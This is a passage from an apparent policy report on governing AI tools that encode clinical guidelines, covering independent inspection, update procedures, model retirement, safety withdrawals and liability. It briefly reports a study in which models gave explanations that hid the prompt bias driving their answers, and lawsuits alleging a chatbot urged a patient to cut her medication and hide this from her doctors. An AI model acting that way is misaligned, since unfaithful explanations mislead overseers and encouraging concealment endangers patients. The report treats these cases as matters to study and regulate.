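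Empirical Health, a health AI company that favours the programme, wrote its description in the pilot's first months, before there were any results. Under its original terms, the pilot ends in January 2027. A decision to extend it should depend on how often physicians changed the AI's decision, how many patients were harmed, and how those figures compare with the figures for renewals by ordinary clinics. The number of prescriptions renewed would measure only how much people used the service.

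Utah can waive its own rules on who may prescribe, but not federal device law. Software that acts without a health professional falls outside the FDA's exclusion for decision support, so a guideline tool that meets its four conditions could lose that exclusion if the supplier let it issue prescriptions.

The FDA also has a staged programme, the TEMPO pilot, which lets selected companies put digital devices into clinical use before full authorisation if they collect data on safety and effectiveness. Empirical Health estimates that the pilot could include about 40 devices, with up to ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. The UK commission proposes something similar, which Healthcare Today's *NHS doctor-led blueprint for AI use in healthcare issues safe adoption* (2026) compares to the L-plates that learner drivers display.

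Staged permission works only if failing a stage has consequences. By the end of a pilot, clinics have reorganised their work around the software, and the officials who approved it may not want to admit that it fell short. Permission should therefore lapse automatically unless the results meet limits that the regulator published at the start. For the diabetes tool, a regulator might first let only specialists see the advice, then extend access to family doctors, and require a new decision before any step towards automatic prescribing.

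### Why the inspector should be separate

A ministry that writes the guideline, runs the software and inspects the results has to investigate itself when a patient comes to harm. The fault could be in its text, its rules or its servers, and any of these findings would embarrass a colleague. Switching the system off would also disrupt every hospital that relies on it. These pressures can affect the judgement of even honest officials, who may ask for another month of data before they act.

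Most of the countries discussed here have only partly separated these roles. In England, NICE writes the guidelines and the MHRA regulates devices, but both belong to the Department of Health and Social Care, which is also responsible for the NHS. The MHRA set up the commission that advised on the MHRA's own future powers, and it will lead much of the follow-up work. The MHRA says the commission's mission included helping the government put the NHS ahead of every other health system in using AI. That aim is reasonable for a health service but awkward for a regulator that may have to tell the same service to stop using a product.

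Roszdravnadzor, Russia's healthcare regulator, is part of the Health Ministry's system. It suspended Botkin.AI, a program for analysing medical images, in November 2023, so it is willing to act against a company's product. It would need much more independence to suspend a national platform that carried out the ministry's own guidelines.

There are good arguments against a separate inspector. It costs money, and a small country may have only a handful of people who understand both clinical rules and language models. Two authorities can give hospitals contradictory instructions. Ministers also answer to parliament for the health service, and may fairly object if an unelected official can switch off a national system.

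These objections affect how a country should arrange the inspection, but they don't justify letting the operator inspect itself. A small country could hire auditors from a university or a foreign regulator. To prevent contradictory instructions, the law can give the inspector authority over safety and leave everything else to the ministry. The inspector doesn't need to be large, but it does need certain powers:

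- It can read the system's logs and override records without asking the operator.
- It receives reports of serious incidents at the same time as the operator.
- It can suspend one recommendation, one release or the whole system without the minister's consent.
- It publishes its findings, including those that clear the system.
- It has a budget that the department running the system cannot cut.

The inspector should not rewrite medical advice. If it thinks a recommendation is dangerous, it can suspend the rule and send the question to the guideline owner's committee, which has the evidence and the specialists. If the inspector rewrote the advice itself, the country would have two guideline bodies, one of them working without a proper review of the research.

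Suspension can harm patients, because doctors lose correct advice along with the wrong advice. The screen should tell doctors what the inspector has suspended and link to the published guideline. The minister can appeal the suspension to a court or an expert panel, but it should remain in force until the appeal is decided.

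## Updating the recommendations and the software

Suspending a rule stops the wrong advice, but somebody then has to replace it. The fault may be in the recommendation, the rules that encode it or the underlying language model. Suppliers often combine changes to all three in one update, although different people have to approve them and each needs its own tests.

| What changes | Example | Who approves it | What to test |
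|---|---|---|---|
| The recommendation, because of new evidence | NICE lowers the age for an urgent CT scan from 60 to 55 | The guideline owner | The new limit and every rule that uses it |
| The encoding, because it contained a mistake | The encoder corrects "over 60" to "60 or over" | A reviewer acting for the guideline owner | The corrected rule, and past patients who may have had wrong advice |
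| The language model | The supplier retires the model that reads doctors' notes | The hospital's clinical safety officer | Every patient fact the model extracts and every text it writes |

Releasing changes to the recommendations and the software separately also makes faults easier to trace. Suppose urgent CT prompts double in the week after an update. If only the age limit changed, the hospital knows to check that change. If the update also included a new model, the cause might instead be that the model is misclassifying "weight stable" as weight loss.

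### How quickly recommendations go out of date

*Strategies for monitoring and updating clinical practice guidelines* cites an older American study, which found that 13 of 17 guidelines needed updating. The study estimated that 90 per cent of guidelines were still valid after 3.6 years, but that half were out of date after 5.8 years. Guideline owners can take longer than that to publish a new version. For nine NICE guidelines updated between 2007 and 2013, the median gap between versions was 7.2 years, according to *Updated recommendations*.

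A guideline may need updating because of only a few recommendations, so update rates for single recommendations are more useful to an encoder than rates for whole guidelines. *Efficiency of pragmatic search strategies to update clinical guidelines recommendations* examined 113 recommendations from four Spanish guidelines. After four to five years, 25 of them potentially needed an update, which is about 5 per cent a year. The searches returned 39,136 references, of which only 69 were key evidence for the sampled recommendations.

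Recommendations go out of date much faster when the disease is new. In *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024) followed 1,182 NICE recommendations on COVID-19 from March 2020 to August 2022. The median recommendation lasted 739 days before NICE changed or withdrew it. Drug recommendations lasted 335 days and other treatment recommendations 775. Recommendations based on numerical evidence lasted 321 days, while those based on the committee's consensus lasted 739.

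The longer figures are a poor measure of how fast evidence changes, because more than half of the recommendations concerned the organisation of services, and NICE often withdrew these. Drug rules need checking most often, at least once a year where new trial results are still coming out.

### Living guidelines

The owner of a living guideline keeps searching for evidence and updates individual recommendations as soon as something relevant appears. For COVID-19, NICE searched for new studies every week, checked ongoing trials every month and asked committee members what was changing in practice. A new trial, a change in the law or a drug safety warning could each trigger an update. NICE published updates an average of 29 days after the trigger, helped by a standing panel of experts and by data that other organisations had already collected.

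Few guideline owners have the resources to keep every recommendation in living mode, updated as new evidence appears. *Prioritising Recommendations for Conversion to Living Mode in the Australasian Bronchiolitis Guideline* gives the usual criteria for choosing which to convert: the question is clinically important, the evidence is uncertain, and new studies that could change the advice are likely to appear.

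The label "living" does not guarantee that anyone has updated the text. *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* found that 13 of 25 "living" evidence reviews had never been updated. Some may have had no new evidence to add, but a reader could not assume so. The source record for each recommendation should therefore include the dates of the last evidence search and the last change.

### GUIDE and its expert panel

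GUIDE, the system that Lin and colleagues tested on NICE material, is meant to shorten the evidence review. Two language models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, independently search the literature, select studies, extract the results and grade the evidence. Another model compares their work and refers disagreements to an expert. During the search, for example, it calls in the expert if one model finds over 30 per cent more records than the other, or if fewer than half of all the records found are common to both.

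The experts confirm the question and the outcomes that matter, and correct the evidence grades. Model agents playing roles such as clinician, health economist and patient then discuss the evidence and draft a recommendation, and the experts decide the final version.

GUIDE's drafts agreed with NICE's recommendations on 11 of the 12 eye-disease questions and on 18 of 20 questions from four other specialties. The eye-disease questions took an average of 162 minutes each, including 47 minutes of expert time. GUIDE found 89 per cent of the studies NICE included.

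Lin and colleagues also tested GUIDE on six questions from guidelines that NICE published after both models were released. GUIDE's recommendations pointed in the same direction as NICE's on all six, so the models were not just reproducing NICE's text. Their training data may still have included many of the underlying trials.

Omissions are the main weakness. GUIDE alerts an expert only when the two models disagree, so a number that both leave out goes unnoticed. All the extraction errors were omissions, which affected 2 per cent of items for the eye questions and 19 per cent for the other specialties. A missing result can change the pooled estimate on which a recommendation depends.

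The single model, without experts or cross-checks, produced drafts that matched NICE's exactly for 6 of the 12 eye questions, compared with 10 for the full system. The difference probably reflects the panel of agents, because experts took no part in the final discussion in either version, although Lin and colleagues treat it as evidence for human involvement.

In the most realistic test, two specialists used GUIDE to update a 2017 NICE recommendation against offering multifocal lenses in cataract surgery, while a separate group updated it without GUIDE. Both groups replaced "do not offer" with advice to consider the lenses. Fifteen cataract doctors then rated the three versions without knowing their source. Two agreed with NICE's 2017 text, ten with the GUIDE version and eleven with the one written without GUIDE. Fifteen raters are too few to show that the two new versions are equally good.

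GUIDE's group finished in 192 minutes and the human group in 23 days, but the two did different work. The human group's committee of eight people, including a lay member, deliberated over three days. In GUIDE's group, model agents played the chair, the patient and the health service's representatives. Part of the time saved therefore came from leaving out people whose agreement gives a guideline its authority.

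The time saved on evidence work is more convincing. The human group spent 138 hours selecting studies, extracting data and grading the evidence, while GUIDE's experts spent about 51 minutes on the same tasks. The search had first returned 9,740 records, so the experts had already limited it to randomised trials and systematic reviews. They also added costs to the outcomes to consider, because GUIDE had left them out.

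### When a model rewrites the text

Models can also redraft a guideline to make it clearer. In *Improving the Understandability of Clinical Guidelines* (Jones, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi, 2026), GPT-4 rewrote 20 guidelines from the NHS Injectable Medicines Guide, which nurses use to prepare and give injections, and three pharmacists compared the new text with the old. According to the summary in *Beyond GPT-4* (Nelson and Wright, 2026), at least one pharmacist found an omission in 30 of 153 subsections, an addition in 7 and a change of meaning in 18. The pharmacists found the new version easier to understand in 26 of 60 ratings.

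Of the problems found, 65 per cent were spotted by only one of the three pharmacists, so a single pharmacist would on average have found between 45 and 57 per cent of the combined total. Some of the problems may have been false alarms, but one reviewer is too few for text about injection doses.

GPT-4 dates from March 2023, so the error rates are a poor guide to current models. Nelson and Wright point out that the same model both edited the text and checked its own edits. They expect better results from newer systems in which a second model reviews the first model's output and ordinary software checks drug names, doses and units. That is plausible, but they did not test it. They also note that injection instructions are a fairly easy case, because most have a clear right answer.

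A rewritten guideline is a new text, even if nobody meant to change the advice, so the guideline owner has to approve it before anyone encodes it.

The Guidelines International Network, an association of guideline developers, has published eight principles for using AI in guideline development: transparency, preplanning, additionality, credibility, ethics, accountability, compliance and evaluation (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2025, *Guidelines International Network*). Additionality means that AI should bring some gain over working without it. Accountability means that people direct the AI's use and are responsible for what they do with its output.

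The principles are general, so the network added a 49-item checklist, which Marques‐Cruz, Sousa‐Pinto and colleagues (2026) describe in *GIN‐McMaster Guideline Development Checklist Extension for Integrating Artificial Intelligence*. Under the checklist, guideline groups should plan how to keep their AI tools current, set criteria for abandoning a tool, and declare financial interests in AI products. ChatGPT proposed 149 items for the checklist, and the working group kept only 13 without real changes. The group has tried the checklist on one guideline, which was mostly finished but had not reached the updating stage. Nobody has yet shown that using the checklist improves guidelines.

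### Learning from practice

A system in daily use collects thousands of records of treatments and outcomes. Turlapov would have AI use these records to update the guideline as often as every day. The main difficulty is confounding, in which something other than the treatment, such as the severity of illness, affects both the doctor's choice and the patient's outcome.

Suppose 1,000 patients receive the treatment in the guideline and 1,000 receive an alternative, which doctors mostly save for the sickest.

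| Patients | Deaths with guideline treatment | Deaths with alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 40 of 800 (5%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Severe illness | 60 of 200 (30%) | 200 of 800 (25%) |
| All | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 208 of 1,000 (20.8%) |

In this example, the alternative appears twice as deadly overall, yet it is better for both mild and severe illness. If all 2,000 patients had received the guideline treatment, 350 would have died, compared with 290 on the alternative. An AI that compared only the totals would strengthen the wrong recommendation.

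Statisticians can correct for severity if somebody recorded it. Often the doctor chose the alternative because the patient looked ill, but didn't record that impression. A larger database doesn't solve this, because it lacks the same information.

The data get worse once doctors start following the system. If doctors accept its advice for 97 per cent of 2,000 patients, only 60 patients receive anything else, and those 60 are likely to be unusual. A model trained on doctors' decisions would also learn from its own earlier advice and count the doctors' acceptance as independent support.

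Following the urgent CT rule could hide evidence against it in this way. Doctors who follow the rule scan few people aged 57, so they find few early pancreatic cancers at that age. If an AI used only scan results to evaluate the rule, the limit of 60 would appear correct. The missed cancers would turn up months later in a cancer registry, and the AI could take them into account only if someone linked the registry to the scan records.

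Practice data can still show that a recommendation needs review. NICE's triggers for updating its COVID-19 guidelines included real-world data showing a change in the disease that significantly affected hospital admissions or deaths. The amount of evidence needed to make a change depends on what is being changed.

| Proposed change | Evidence to require first |
|---|---|
| Prefer a different drug | Randomised trials, pooled and graded; practice data as support only |
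| Change the age or test result that prompts an investigation | Studies that also followed people below the limit |
| Warn about a newly discovered harm | A regulator's safety notice or credible case reports, without waiting for a trial |
| Change a hospital's first-choice antibiotic | Recent resistance results from its own laboratory |
| Reword a confusing sentence | Override records, and the committee's confirmation of what it meant |

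When a trial is impossible, for instance because the disease is very rare, researchers should publish their plan before they analyse the records, adjust for known differences between patients and repeat the analysis on another country's data. Even then, the resulting recommendation should usually be conditional.

Where the guideline owner considers two treatments equally acceptable, the system could help run a trial by assigning one at random. The trial would need ethical approval and normally the patient's consent. It would give far better evidence than years of records in which the doctor chose the treatment.

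### From a proposal to a release

Suppose new studies suggest that doctors should consider an urgent CT scan from age 55 instead of 60. This hypothetical change shows what each step has to produce.

| Step | What happens to the CT recommendation |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Cancer specialists ask NICE to lower the limit and describe the patients it would affect |
| Evidence file | NICE's team collects and grades the studies and estimates how many extra scans hospitals would need |
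| Independent review | People who did not prepare the file look for missed studies and errors |
| Signature | NICE approves the exact wording and the date it takes effect |
| Re-encoding | The encoding team changes `X >= 60` to `X >= 55`, and a second person compares the rule with the signed text |
| Retest | Testers run patients aged 54, 55 and 56, then every other test patient |
| Limited release | Four family practices use the new release for a month |
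| Monitoring | The hospital compares the number of prompts with the forecast and reads the overrides |
| Rollback | If results breach a limit set in advance, the practices return to the previous release |

When the team re-encodes a changed age limit, it also needs to update the rule for using ultrasound when CT isn't available. The old limit may remain in the on-screen text, the test patients and the solved examples that the encoding model copies, so the team should search all three.

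The team must retest the system to show that nothing else changed. The simplest method is to run the old and new releases on the same stored patient facts and list every difference. Suppose the facts come from 20,000 consultations, nine of which involve patients aged 55 to 59 with weight loss and another listed feature. The new release should produce exactly nine extra CT prompts. If a 70-year-old loses a prompt that the old release gave, the team has introduced an error and must stop.

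The limited release is meant to find faults such as a broken link or a confusing sentence. At the same rate, four practices with 10,000 consultations a month between them would see four or five new prompts a month. That is enough to find such faults, but too few to show whether earlier scans save lives.

Rolling back faulty software to the previous release also restores the age limit of 60, which NICE has replaced. The screen must then show doctors a notice that the software has no current advice for patients aged 55 to 59, with a link to NICE's text. The hospital must also use the release number in the log to find the patients the faulty release affected and tell their doctors, because restoring the software does not help a patient who has already gone home without a scan.

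Throughout the procedure, only named people should be able to change the guideline store, and the software should reject any rule without a valid digital signature.

### When a supplier retires a model

Companies that rent out language models regularly withdraw old ones, sometimes with only a few months' notice. The hospital then has to change models even if nothing is wrong with the guideline or the rules. Some services also offer a general name that always refers to the latest version, so the model can change without any visible sign. A hospital should always specify a fixed version.

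A newer model may not be a safe replacement, even if it scores higher on medical tests. Murin's two versions of GPT-5.4 often chose different reasons for the same admission. A replacement may also handle "not documented" differently, which would change how often the system asks doctors for missing facts.

A rule executor reduces the work of testing the replacement model. The hospital runs both models on the same records and compares the patient facts. If 3,000 records contain 12 facts each and the models disagree on 3 per cent of them, reviewers have 1,080 facts to check, which takes 18 hours at a minute each. They should also check a random sample of the facts on which the models agree. If the model chooses the treatment itself, reviewers have to grade whole recommendations again.

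The contract should require the supplier to give more notice of a model change than the hospital needs for testing, and to keep the old model available for some time after the switch, because the hospital can't roll back without it. A hospital that runs an open model on its own machines can keep it as long as it likes, but has to maintain the equipment and security itself. It may also keep an outdated model because nobody forces it to change.

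### Urgent safety withdrawals

Even 29 days is too long when a regulator withdraws a dangerous drug, so the hospital needs a faster procedure used only to switch advice off. Two authorised people, such as the duty pharmacist and a senior doctor, should be able to stop a recommendation within hours. A replacement then goes through the normal steps.

The team should disable only the rules that recommend starting or continuing the drug, including those that offer it as a second choice. Searching for the drug's name and disabling every rule that mentions it would also remove warnings against using it in pregnancy or kidney disease, and patients who already take the drug still need those warnings.

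The screen should tell doctors what has been removed and why, with a link to the regulator's notice. It should also show the regulator's advice for patients already taking the drug, because stopping some drugs suddenly is dangerous. Hospitals should rehearse the procedure, since they may go years without needing it.

### What regulators allow without a new approval

If the product is a medical device, the supplier may need a regulator's permission for some changes. In the United States, the supplier can ask for that permission in advance through a "predetermined change control plan", which Congress authorised in December 2022. The FDA finalised guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. A plan describes the changes the supplier intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks of each. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with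 the device, the supplier can make those changes without a new submission.

A plan could cover replacing a numerical limit after the guideline owner changes it, with the retest described above. It might also cover a new language model if the supplier specified the test cases and pass marks. "We will switch to a better model" would probably be too vague, because the FDA expects specific changes that the supplier can verify. The device must also keep its intended use, so a plan could not turn a diabetes tool into a cancer tool. Software outside the FDA's definition of a device needs no plan, and the hospital using it has to control the changes alone.

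EU device rules have no exact equivalent. For the highest-risk devices, the supplier needs the notified body's approval for changes that could affect safety or performance. For many other devices, the notified body approves the supplier's quality system and inspects sample products, and the supplier must report substantial changes to that system or to the range of devices. A supplier should agree early with its notified body on which guideline updates count as routine.

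Some older devices, approved under the EU's previous rules, can stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028 only if their makers don't significantly change the design or intended purpose. Makers can normally correct a small software fault, but they can't make a major change to the algorithm. This rule gives suppliers of old guideline tools a reason to postpone improvements, so hospitals should ask whether it applies before buying one.

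The AI Act is closer to the American approach. A change that the supplier planned and documented in the first assessment doesn't count as a "substantial modification", so it doesn't require another assessment under the act, but the device rules still apply to it.

### How often to update

Daily updating is most attractive for drug treatments in a fast-moving disease. NICE's COVID-19 drug recommendations lasted a median of 335 days, so cutting the delay from 29 days to one would have kept doctors up to date for about four more weeks per recommendation. Those four weeks matter much less for a recommendation that lasts five years.

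A country with 1,000 encoded recommendations would need to change about 50 a year at the Spanish rate. Without GUIDE, each change might take 138 hours of evidence work, as in the cataract test, plus 180 hours of committee time if all eight members worked three full days. GUIDE could cut the evidence work to about two hours but would not reduce the committee's time, so the total would fall by 43 per cent, from 318 hours to about 182. Fifty changes would still take more than 9,000 hours a year, the work of five or six full-time experts.

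If AI redrafted all 1,000 recommendations every day, reading each draft for five minutes would take reviewers 83 hours a day, and they would soon be approving text they had not read.

Testing also limits how often the software can be updated. A hospital whose system advises on 50,000 patients a year needs 22 days to collect 3,000 patients for a silent run, so it could not finish one for a release that lasted only a day. A new model needs a full silent run, but a change to a single limit may not.

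Guideline owners can use software to search for evidence every day. They can publish ordinary changes once a month, make urgent withdrawals the same day, and convene the committee sooner when results from a major trial come out. Each monthly release should include a short list of changed recommendations, so that a doctor who learned a previous age limit finds out about the change before seeing the next patient.

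## Answering for harm

Sooner or later, news that a recommendation has been urgently withdrawn will fail to reach a doctor in time. Suppose a guideline recommends 20 mg a day of a fictional blood thinner for patients with reduced kidney function. On 3 March the guideline owner withdraws that dose after reports of serious bleeding and replaces it with 10 mg. On 13 March a hospital's system still recommends 20 mg for a 78-year-old woman. Her doctor accepts the advice, and four days later she is in intensive care with a bleeding stomach ulcer.

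### Finding out who failed

Any of seven parties could have caused this, and several may have failed at once.

| Party | Possible failure | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline owner | Changed its web page but sent no withdrawal notice | The owner's log of notices |
| Encoder | Corrected the main rule but left 20 mg in a second one | The signed rules compared with the text of 3 March |
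| Software maker | Received the corrected rules but did not send them to hospitals | The maker's delivery log |
| Model supplier | Supplied a model that wrote "20 mg" when the rule executor had returned 10 mg | The executor's output compared with the text on screen |
| Hospital | Postponed installing the correction | The installation log |
| Clinician | Saw a withdrawal notice and prescribed 20 mg anyway | The text on screen and the doctor's recorded reason |
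| Ministry | Ran the national rule store and left the old edition live | The store's change history |

Investigators should first run the patient's stored facts through the same release again. If the rule executor returns 20 mg, the fault is in the rules or their delivery. If it returns 10 mg, the model probably changed the number when it wrote up the result. When a model chooses the dose itself, this test is much weaker, because a second run may give a different answer.

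Dates further narrow down who is responsible. Suppose the encoder signed the corrected rule on 5 March, the maker sent it out on 6 March and the hospital planned to install it on 20 March. If a patient was harmed a week after the maker sent it out, the hospital had the correction but had not installed it, though the maker may share the blame if it labelled the correction a routine update. A hospital that used an AI-drafted interim guideline on its own responsibility, as Turlapov proposes, would also have to answer for the text.

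### The decision record

Investigators can reach these findings only if the software saves a record each time it gives advice.

| Field | Entry in this case | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Release number | 7.3 | Whether the hospital had installed the correction, which came in 7.4 |
| Guideline version and last check for changes | January edition, last checked on 2 March | Whether the withdrawal had reached the software |
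| Patient facts used | Age 78; kidney result of 11 March, with its source | Whether the rule applied to her |
| Rules fired or passages retrieved | Rule 212, which returned 20 mg | Whether the rule or the model produced the dose |
| Text shown | The full advice and any warnings | What the doctor could have noticed |
| Clinician's action and reason | Accepted at 10:42, no reason given | Whether the doctor relied on the advice |

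The software should save the text exactly as it appeared, because the hospital may be unable to recreate it after the supplier retires the model. Staff should add any correction as a new entry and leave the original in place. The hospital also needs its own copy, in case the supplier closes or disputes what happened.

People who take advice from ordinary chatbots have no such protection. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* quotes Binghamton University researchers, who point out that no record of harmful advice exists outside the chatbot company's platform.

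An investigator might instead ask the model why it recommended 20 mg. The model would probably give a sensible answer about kidney function and the guideline. But it has no memory of the consultation beyond the text it receives now, and it could give the same answer if it had miscopied the executor's 10 mg.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues rearranged the worked examples in prompts to GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 so that the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Newer models' explanations may be more accurate, but an investigator needs independent evidence to tell whether they are. The record can include a model's explanation if the explanation is labelled as model output.

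### Claims against the doctor and the hospital

To win a negligence claim in England, a patient must show that someone owed her a duty of care, fell below the required standard and caused her injury. Under *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), doctors meet the standard if they act in a way that a responsible body of doctors would accept. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added that a court can reject that body's opinion if it does not withstand logical analysis.

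The doctor could argue that colleagues also rely on the hospital's approved system for doses. This defence is reasonable if the screen presented the recommendation as current, but weak if the screen showed a withdrawal notice or if 20 mg was plainly dangerous for this patient. Whether a doctor followed a guideline doesn't by itself determine whether the doctor was negligent.

An NHS patient would normally sue the hospital trust, which is liable for its employees' negligence and can be negligent itself, for example by leaving a safety correction uninstalled for a week. The patient can't sue the software because AI has no legal personality in England and Wales. Gowling WLG reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, chaired by a senior judge, has confirmed this.

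She also has to show that the higher dose caused the bleed. Suppose 3 in 100 similar patients bleed on 20 mg and 1 in 100 on 10 mg. The extra dose then accounts for two of every three bleeds, so the chance that it caused hers is about 67 per cent, and an English civil court requires more than 50. If instead 2 in 100 bleed on 10 mg, the chance is 33 per cent and her claim would probably fail, although the system made the same mistake. Judges are cautious with such statistics and also look at the individual patient.

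### The EU's new rules for software makers

Patients in the European Union will soon have an easier claim against the software maker. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products, expressly including software, even if nobody was careless. It applies to products first sold or put into use after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected by one day in May. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, although a major modification may bring an old tool under the new rules.

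The 20 mg dose was correct when the maker released the software, and manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect arose later. They lose that defence if they still control the software and the defect results from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Being able to send updates counts as control. But the EU directive's introductory notes discuss missing updates mainly as a security problem, so courts may have to decide whether failing to update a dose also counts. The notes also protect a maker whose customer fails to install an update, which could help the maker here.

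The maker can't reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the doctor who accepted the dose, or by relying on its contract with the hospital. Telling doctors to check every dose doesn't make a defective product safe. The notes count some human error as foreseeable, such as a machine operator's loss of concentration. A court might also see it as foreseeable that a tired doctor would accept the thirtieth recommendation of the day. If a defective model caused the error, the patient can also claim against the model's supplier, though the supplier may argue that the maker's design or instructions were to blame.

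The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. But courts can order the maker to disclose its records, and must presume a defect if the maker refuses or if the product lacks logging that the law requires. They must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. Patients have three years to sue after they learn of the harm, the defect and who is liable. Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on sale, or 25 if the injury was slow to appear, so hospitals shouldn't delete decision records after two or three years.

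The directive does not treat information as a product. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, reached a similar result under the old rules in *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021). An Austrian newspaper mistakenly advised readers with rheumatic pain to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader kept it on for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction. The court ruled that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, although the reader might have other claims, for example if the publisher was at fault.

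A guideline PDF that gives the wrong dose resembles the newspaper. A program that applies a rule to the patient's kidney result and returns a dose of 20 mg is much more clearly a product. Retrieval software that only displays the guideline's own text is harder to classify.

This distinction creates a risk for companies that use rules signed by a ministry. A ministry that gives the rules away outside any commercial activity may not be liable under the directive, while a company that builds them into its product is liable for errors in them. The company has a defence if legal requirements caused the defect, but a ministry's encouragement to use the rules probably isn't enough. The ministry could solve this by making the rules compulsory or agreeing to cover the cost of errors in them. A hospital that builds its own system may count as its manufacturer, because the directive covers products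 that organisations develop for their own use.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Germany published its act on 27 October and went further than the directive by letting courts order third parties, such as suppliers and regulators, to disclose evidence, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). The Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported the next day that Spain was still at an early stage. Patients in a country that misses the deadline generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

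Since 30 September, Italian law has given people harmed by an AI system a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against the liability insurer, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to prove. Members of the European Parliament were split in October over bringing such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

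### Britain and the United States

The new directive does not apply in Great Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 was written with physical products in mind. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, has proposed in *Product liability* that software and AI be treated as products. Its consultation runs until 14 January 2027, after which the government would have to decide whether to legislate.

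Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* describes an unusual part of the proposal that would apply when a defect is exceptionally hard to prove. The maker would have to either accept the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50 per cent of the claim's value, or try to prove that its product was not defective. Patients with strong cases might receive less under this approach, but those who now have no realistic means of proof would gain.

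American patients sue doctors for negligence under state law, and states differ on whether software is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that a publisher was not liable under product law to two readers who were poisoned after relying on its mushroom guide. But in *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the same court upheld a company's liability for an aviation chart that reproduced a faulty government landing procedure. A company that turns an official guideline into software is in a position much like the chart maker's.

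Makers can argue that they only had to warn the doctor. Most states apply this rule to prescription drugs and many devices. The strictest form of FDA approval also blocks many claims under state law, as the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). Makers of guideline software that falls outside the FDA's definition of a device lack this second defense, because their software has no FDA approval.

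### Suing a public authority

In England, a patient would struggle to win damages from NICE for a bad recommendation. The Supreme Court confirmed in *N v Poole Borough Council* (2019) that a public body doesn't owe someone a duty of care merely because it has statutory powers that could have protected them. Courts can review whether NICE acted lawfully and fairly, and in 2008 they required it to release the working version of an economic model to a drug company. Judicial review can correct a decision but doesn't normally compensate a patient.

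The US government accepts liability for some negligence but exempts policy choices by its officials. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a case about the approval of a polio vaccine, the Supreme Court held that the exemption does not cover officials who break a specific mandatory rule. The choice of a recommended dose would probably be exempt, but failure to send a legally required withdrawal notice might not be.

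Article 1069 of Russia's Civil Code provides compensation for harm caused by unlawful acts or omissions of state bodies, so a patient in Russia would have to show that the ministry acted unlawfully. In any country, a ministry takes on more legal risk if it also runs the software, because a patient can then complain about a badly run service as well as bad guidance.

### The lawsuits so far

No court appears to have decided who pays when a clinician follows a language model's wrong advice. The recent American lawsuits concern people who consulted ChatGPT themselves, and the allegations in those cases remain unproven.

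David Rosenthal, a Washington man, is suing OpenAI in San Francisco. According to CBS News, he claims that ChatGPT helped him choose drugs and doses, supported his decision not to take a prescribed mood stabiliser, and contributed to a mental health crisis that put him in hospital. He acknowledges in his complaint that ChatGPT sometimes urged him to follow his doctor's orders. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* covers another case, which accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence.

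The parents of Bowen Wan, who died in February 2026, allege that ChatGPT encouraged her to reduce her epilepsy medication and hide the change from her doctors. OpenAI said the case involved an older version of ChatGPT, according to Robinson & Cole's *When an AI Chatbot's Reassurance Becomes a Risk*. The court will therefore need to know what that version told her, and a current version can't show this. A ruling for the families would not settle how much responsibility shifts to a doctor when the model's advice reaches the patient through that doctor.

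### Reporting the error

The hospital that discovers the withdrawn dose should report it the same day, without waiting to learn who failed. It should send the report to the software maker, the device regulator and the guideline owner at the same time, because a maker may be slow to publicise its own mistake. The hospital also has to tell the patient what happened, and in England healthcare providers have a legal duty to do this and apologise.

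Legal reporting deadlines are much longer. EU device makers have up to 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration, and 2 for a serious public health threat. American makers usually have 30 days. If the software isn't legally a device, these duties don't apply, so the hospital has to write them into its contract.

Suppose 40 hospitals use release 7.3 and each gives the withdrawn advice to three patients a day. In the ten days to 13 March, 1,200 patients receive it. If the other 39 hospitals hear nothing for another 15 days, 1,755 more will.

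The maker therefore needs a current list of which sites use which release, with a contact at each who can act at night. It tells every site to switch off rule 212 and telephones any that haven't confirmed within two hours. Each hospital then searches its decision records since 3 March for the rule and contacts every patient who may still be taking 20 mg. Sites on other releases have to check whether those releases contain the same rule.

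Clinicians also need to know where to report. In Britain, anyone can report a problem with a medical device through the Yellow Card scheme, but according to Gowling WLG's account of the National Commission's call for evidence, many clinicians don't know that the scheme covers devices with AI. Respondents widely supported a central reporting system. The commission later recommended a national learning function, according to Mondaq. Hospitals could use it to learn about faults in products they are considering buying.

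### Should clinicians pay for advice they can't check?

The case for holding clinicians liable is that only they see both the patient and the advice, and they may check less carefully if they face no consequences for mistakes. But the doctor in this case could have found the withdrawal only by looking up the guideline. If a doctor receives 30 recommendations a day, looking up each one for two minutes would take an hour and defeat much of the system's purpose. Automation bias also makes some missed errors predictable, so the makers and hospitals that design the work should plan for them.

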